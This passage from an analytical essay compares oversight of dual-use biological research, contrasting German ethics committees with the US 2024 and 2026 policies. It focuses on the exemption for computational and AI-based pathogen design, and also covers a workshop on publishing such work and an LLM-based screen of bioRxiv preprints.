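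Peers may also be too lenient. Academics know that their own projects will come up for review one day, and few of them can judge what a criminal or a foreign army could do with a result. The model statute requires all members of a German committee to have research experience, which excludes ordinary members of the public. Sahoo and colleagues want seats for affected communities, whose members would have less reason to protect the profession but could also block unpopular research.

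The record so far gives more reason to worry that committees are too weak than that they censor research. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, and the German committees advised completely against about 7% of the cases they reported. These figures leave out projects that researchers abandoned or never proposed because they expected trouble, so they don't rule out a chilling effect. But the Zurich team went ahead despite clear advice, which suggests that at least some researchers are not easily deterred.

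In Germany, the greater threat to academic freedom may come from giving the committees new tasks. Politicians increasingly want research institutions to screen foreign partners and protect national technology. A statement submitted to the German Bundestag proposes research-security commissions at every university, modelled on the ethics committees. In their preface to the 2024 report, the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina warned against overburdening the existing committees, whose main skill is judging how people could misuse particular results and methods. A committee that also had to decide which countries' scientists are acceptable partners would be carrying out government policy, even if all its members were professors.

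## United States rules on biological research and the exemption for computation

American universities that want federal money for biology have to accept the conditions attached to it, whereas German researchers can ignore their committees' advice. The American conditions have changed twice since 2024. Under both versions, some laboratory work needs a formal review, but purely computational research mostly does not, even if it produces an AI model that designs new proteins or viruses.

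### The 2024 policy

In May 2024, the U.S. Government issued a single policy to replace the rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) that had followed the H5N1 dispute. The policy was due to take effect a year later. *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024) describes two categories of laboratory work that would need review. Category 1, DURC, covered a project if it used a pathogen or toxin from a long list, if experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as easier spread, and if the university or the funder judged that someone could misuse the results to do serious harm. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which experiments have made more contagious, more harmful or better at getting past existing immunity. Researchers could create one from any pathogen, listed or not.

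A university committee, called an institutional review entity, and the funding agency would each assess projects in both categories. The government department that oversees the agency would also review Category 2 projects. The government could still fund this work if, among other conditions, the benefits justified the risks and no safer method would answer the same question.

The policy's requirements did not apply to purely computational research. It encouraged universities to oversee such work, but did not require them to, when the work might produce a model that could directly help someone design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. Researchers could choose to ask the same questions about a model as about an experiment, including whether to build it, and then publish all, part or none of it. They faced no penalty if they didn't. But the guidance did give universities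 that wanted to oversee this work a fairly narrow description of the models that deserved further review.

### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline. The order also told agencies to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order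 Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*.

Meanwhile, NIH stopped funding some projects. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend funding for other dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was in place.

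NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak, and the 2024 list of agents had left it out. Some of the other paused projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen, so it is hard to see what risk the government reduced by stopping them.

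Some scientists supported the order. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, gave it cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. Other experts thought the wording was too vague and broad. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the order but warned that it endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats.

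### A workshop on publishing computational biology

In April 2025, a few weeks before the order, the National Academies held a workshop on how researchers should share computational biology. Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-chaired it, thought that only a small portion of such research raised clear concerns about DURC or enhanced pandemic pathogens. That is a good argument against reviewing all of it equally closely, but someone still has to identify the research that raises those concerns.

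Several speakers doubted that journal editors could screen research for risks. Valda Vinson of *Science* pointed out that journals come last in the process, and Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press wanted funders and researchers to look for risks before the work began. Journals also have no influence over developers who never submit a paper, and Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted that some simply post their models on their own websites.

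A release is also permanent. Steinn Sigurðsson, who spoke for a large preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, had learned that taking something down can draw attention to it, so leaving it up is sometimes safer.

Sean Ekins told the National Academies that his article on nerve agents had gone online unintentionally and was free to read for a month. People who wanted to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons, later contacted him, and he refused to help. He would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences. His account strengthens the case against publishing the article, because the publicity reached people with bad intentions, but it does not show that any of them made progress without his help.

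The speakers disagreed about whether openness should remain the default. Gitter wanted controlled access only where there was a very specific need. Feilim Mac Gabhann, a journal editor at Johns Hopkins University, said that 98% of published studies in computational science share their code, so a different default would change how almost the whole field works. His colleague Gigi Gronvall argued that restrictions have already done harm. She thinks scientists know too little about the H5N1 viruses now infecting birds and cows partly because research on them has been so difficult.

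Michael Imperiale questioned whether total openness should be the default. Dangerous work in biology used to be expensive, and few people could do it, but it has become cheaper and easier. Scientists already restrict access to data about research participants, so he thought similar controls were worth exploring, though he did not know how they would work.

As a compromise, Sever suggested that researchers release a little at first and more as they learn about the risks. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that this would work for a design tool, because people either have access to it or they don't. That is true of a downloaded copy, but not of a hosted tool like those in NTI's framework.

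The outcome of any check before release also depends on who does it. James Diggans told the National Academies that when his group consulted reviewers about the DNA-screening paper, the reviewers' advice depended largely on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, because authors may keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. Reviewers of the protein model ESM3 agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company that built it asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks.

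### What is already on bioRxiv

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much worrying material biologists already post openly. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 from bioRxiv, a large biology preprint server. A program searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents and related technical and policy terms, and kept 2,361 papers (4.5%). The team had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the most recent 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC, three concerned pandemic pathogens, and the team devised the other five to detect hazardous technical detail. The model scored each paper three times, and the team flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was at least 3.

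The team flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers: 114 for DURC, 142 for pandemic pathogens and 53 for technical detail, with some papers in more than one group. All 1,000 had already passed the keyword search, so the 23% rate does not apply to bioRxiv as a whole. If that rate held for all 2,361 papers, the flagged papers would make up about 1% of the original collection.

Even that figure is uncertain. Experts did not check the scores on a large scale, and the model did not read the full papers, where most technical detail would be. Its repeated scores were consistent enough for tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria, and for firm conclusions on none. When a second model scored the same papers, the average was 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flagged papers probably depends heavily on the choice of model. Some criteria also have different names in different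 tables, which makes it hard to know what the model was scoring. The fourth, for example, is "altered host range" in one table and "enhanced transmissibility" in another.

The team also tested 500 bioRxiv papers that had not passed the keyword search and 500 from another server. Both groups scored close to zero, which shows that the model can screen out unrelated work. A harder test would have used harmless papers about the same pathogens. One flagged preprint, for example, studied how bat coronaviruses might infect people, which public health agencies need to know. The keyword search could also miss a paper that described a general AI design tool but named no dangerous agent, so the study is weak evidence of how much hazardous computational work is public.

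Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors could tick a box to declare dual-use content, and that journals could keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to verified researchers. Under the second proposal, everything the study flagged would remain public, because all of it was in titles and abstracts. The team also released its annotated data so that others could check the work, but a public list of papers scored for danger creates the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

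### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes in a biological agent and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects and re-creating an extinct one. The consequences can include an outbreak, damage to farming or an information hazard.

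| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | A list for Category 1, any pathogen for Category 2 | Any biological agent |
| Most dangerous laboratory work | Eligible for funds after review | No federal funds |
| Federal review | The funding agency, plus its department for Category 2 | One independent body for all agencies |
| Purely computational research | Voluntary oversight of the riskiest models | Not prohibited unless it involves an entity of concern |
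| Penalty | Loss of current and future funds, with no set period | Loss of current funds and up to five years without new ones |

A proposal for laboratory work would go through these steps:

1. The principal investigator, who leads the project, decides whether it is or could become dangerous gain-of-function research and attests to the answer in writing. A university official certifies that the application is accurate.
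2. If the project might qualify, the investigator and the institutional review entity write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before applying. The entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
3. If the agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include changes to the experiments that keep them from becoming the prohibited kind.
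4. The independent federal body reviews these documents, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation. The agency then decides. Urgent projects can get a review within 30 days.
5. The review entity checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

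Unlike an institutional review board, the review entity has to consider harm to society. Universities are encouraged but not required to include members of the local community on it.

The federal body can audit a random sample of up to a quarter of negative attestations each year. A university can lose its federal research funds over a false attestation and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. Investigators can face the same penalty for failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. They therefore have good reason to report doubtful cases, which could overwhelm the federal body, or to avoid the subject.

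Universities that receive federal life-science money must also evaluate projects funded by other sources and report any gain-of-function research among them every year. The policy does not ban that research, and the government acknowledges that a complete ban would require a new law.

The rules on publication are much lighter. Journals "could consider" reviewing these papers more strictly, and authors describe their precautions if a journal asks. However, as a condition of funding, an agency can require researchers to manage how they share information. That might conflict with NSDD-189, which allows such limits on unclassified fundamental research only under a statute. The new policy cites a federal statute as part of its authority, but it is unclear whether that statute would support limits on publication.

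### What the computational clause allows

The 2026 policy allows researchers to develop biological models and software and to use them "to design novel forms of biological agents". Such work is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". That exception covers research in a country of concern, and research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to make or modify a computer-designed agent and the result would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

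Computational biologists may still have to complete paperwork despite the exemption. Universities must evaluate all their life-science research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data. An investigator would probably have to attest that a computational project was not gain-of-function research. That should usually be easy, because the definition of gain-of-function research requires work with a biological agent, and a design in a computer file is not one.

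Suppose a group of computer scientists gets a federal grant to study a virus, invented for this example, that makes hens lay fewer eggs. Their model designs 500 new forms of the virus and predicts that 20 would spread between farms faster than the natural form. The group never handles a virus. Its leader attests that the project is not gain-of-function research, and under this policy the group can post the model and all 500 designs online. The group could not use federal money to do the same work with a partner at a listed institute abroad, but that institute could still download the designs.

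A virologist at another university then proposes to make three of the 20 designs to find out whether the existing vaccine for hens would stop them. The policy now applies, because faster spread is one of the seven outcomes and a serious egg shortage could count as a significant consequence. The virologist and the review entity change the experiment to make only a harmless fragment of each virus and test whether antibodies from vaccinated hens recognise it. The federal body takes 80 days to agree that this is not the prohibited kind of research, and the review entity checks the project every year. If the virologist had insisted on making whole viruses that were expected to spread faster, the agency would probably have had to refuse.

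The virologist needed several reviews to make three fragments in a closed laboratory, while the computer scientists needed only an attestation to publish 20 complete designs. This difference makes sense as protection against accidents, because a computer file cannot infect chickens. It makes much less sense as protection against misuse, because someone who wanted to harm farms would not apply for a federal grant, and a private laboratory with no federal money could make all 20 viruses without breaking the policy.

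### The case for leaving computation free

Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in biology, defended computational work at the workshop. She regards designs on a computer as hypotheses that become a biological danger only when somebody makes them. In 2025, she thought AI tools could design simple molecules well but lacked the data for complex tasks such as making a highly transmissible virus. These tools also help scientists design vaccines and antibodies, so restricting them would slow the response to an outbreak.

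Restrictions are also hard to enforce. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, noted that people can move computational work to another country more easily than they can move a laboratory. Sigurðsson thought limits on information usually delay its spread without preventing it. But a delay can be valuable, as it was for the Paraphrase team.

These arguments are strong against compulsory review of every computational project, but weaker against review of the few models that the 2024 guidance described. The 2026 policy has no equivalent of that guidance, although the White House will set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. A university can still choose to use the 2024 questions. Lawrence Livermore is already extending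 its DURC reviews to computational work, though Brase said it lacked the tools and policies to make consistent decisions.

Exempting computation also makes safety depend more on later checks, especially those by DNA manufacturers. In the United States these checks have relied on voluntary guidance. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other technology executives and scientists in asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for online orders of synthetic DNA. The exemption would be easier to defend if Congress agreed, because the checks would then cover people who never apply for federal grants.

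### Criticism of the policy

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, *Science*). It could prove too restrictive because one of the seven outcomes is a change in which species an agent infects, and much ordinary biological research involves such changes. It could prove too permissive because a footnote calls for weighing the possible harm against the benefit of new medicines, which a lenient official could use to approve almost anything. The policy also allows potentially dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but its definition of a risk plan rules out using the plan to allow such research.

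Gronvall believes the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. According to 虎嗅网, she also pointed out that researchers run experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

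NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the new federal body by arguing that funders should not judge their own projects. That answers a fair complaint about NIH's role in the H5N1 dispute. But the funding agencies will set it up, so the new body's independence will depend heavily on whom they appoint.

A *New York Times* opinion piece about the 2024 policy, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called on Congress to regulate research on enhanced pandemic pathogens regardless of who funds it. It also called for government rules on AI and other computational tools. The 2026 policy has not filled either gap, so it could be too lax about a model that designs dangerous viruses. It could also be too strict about tuberculosis experiments.

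### The agencies' guidance

The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies interpret it. One section gives them 180 days to issue guidance, until mid-January 2027, while another gives them 120 days, until mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline and gives the government 90 days to create the federal review body. It is unclear whether any agency published its guidance in time.

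Universities also have 180 days to set up their review entities, appoint a contact for gain-of-function research and establish annual training. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) advises them to read the full policy now. If an agency waited until January to issue its guidance, universities would have to finish these preparations before knowing exactly what it expected.

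In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. NIH will lift the pause only when the agencies have published their guidance and the federal review body exists. Researchers can then submit their paused projects for review under the new process, but NIH will restore funding only to projects that do not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.
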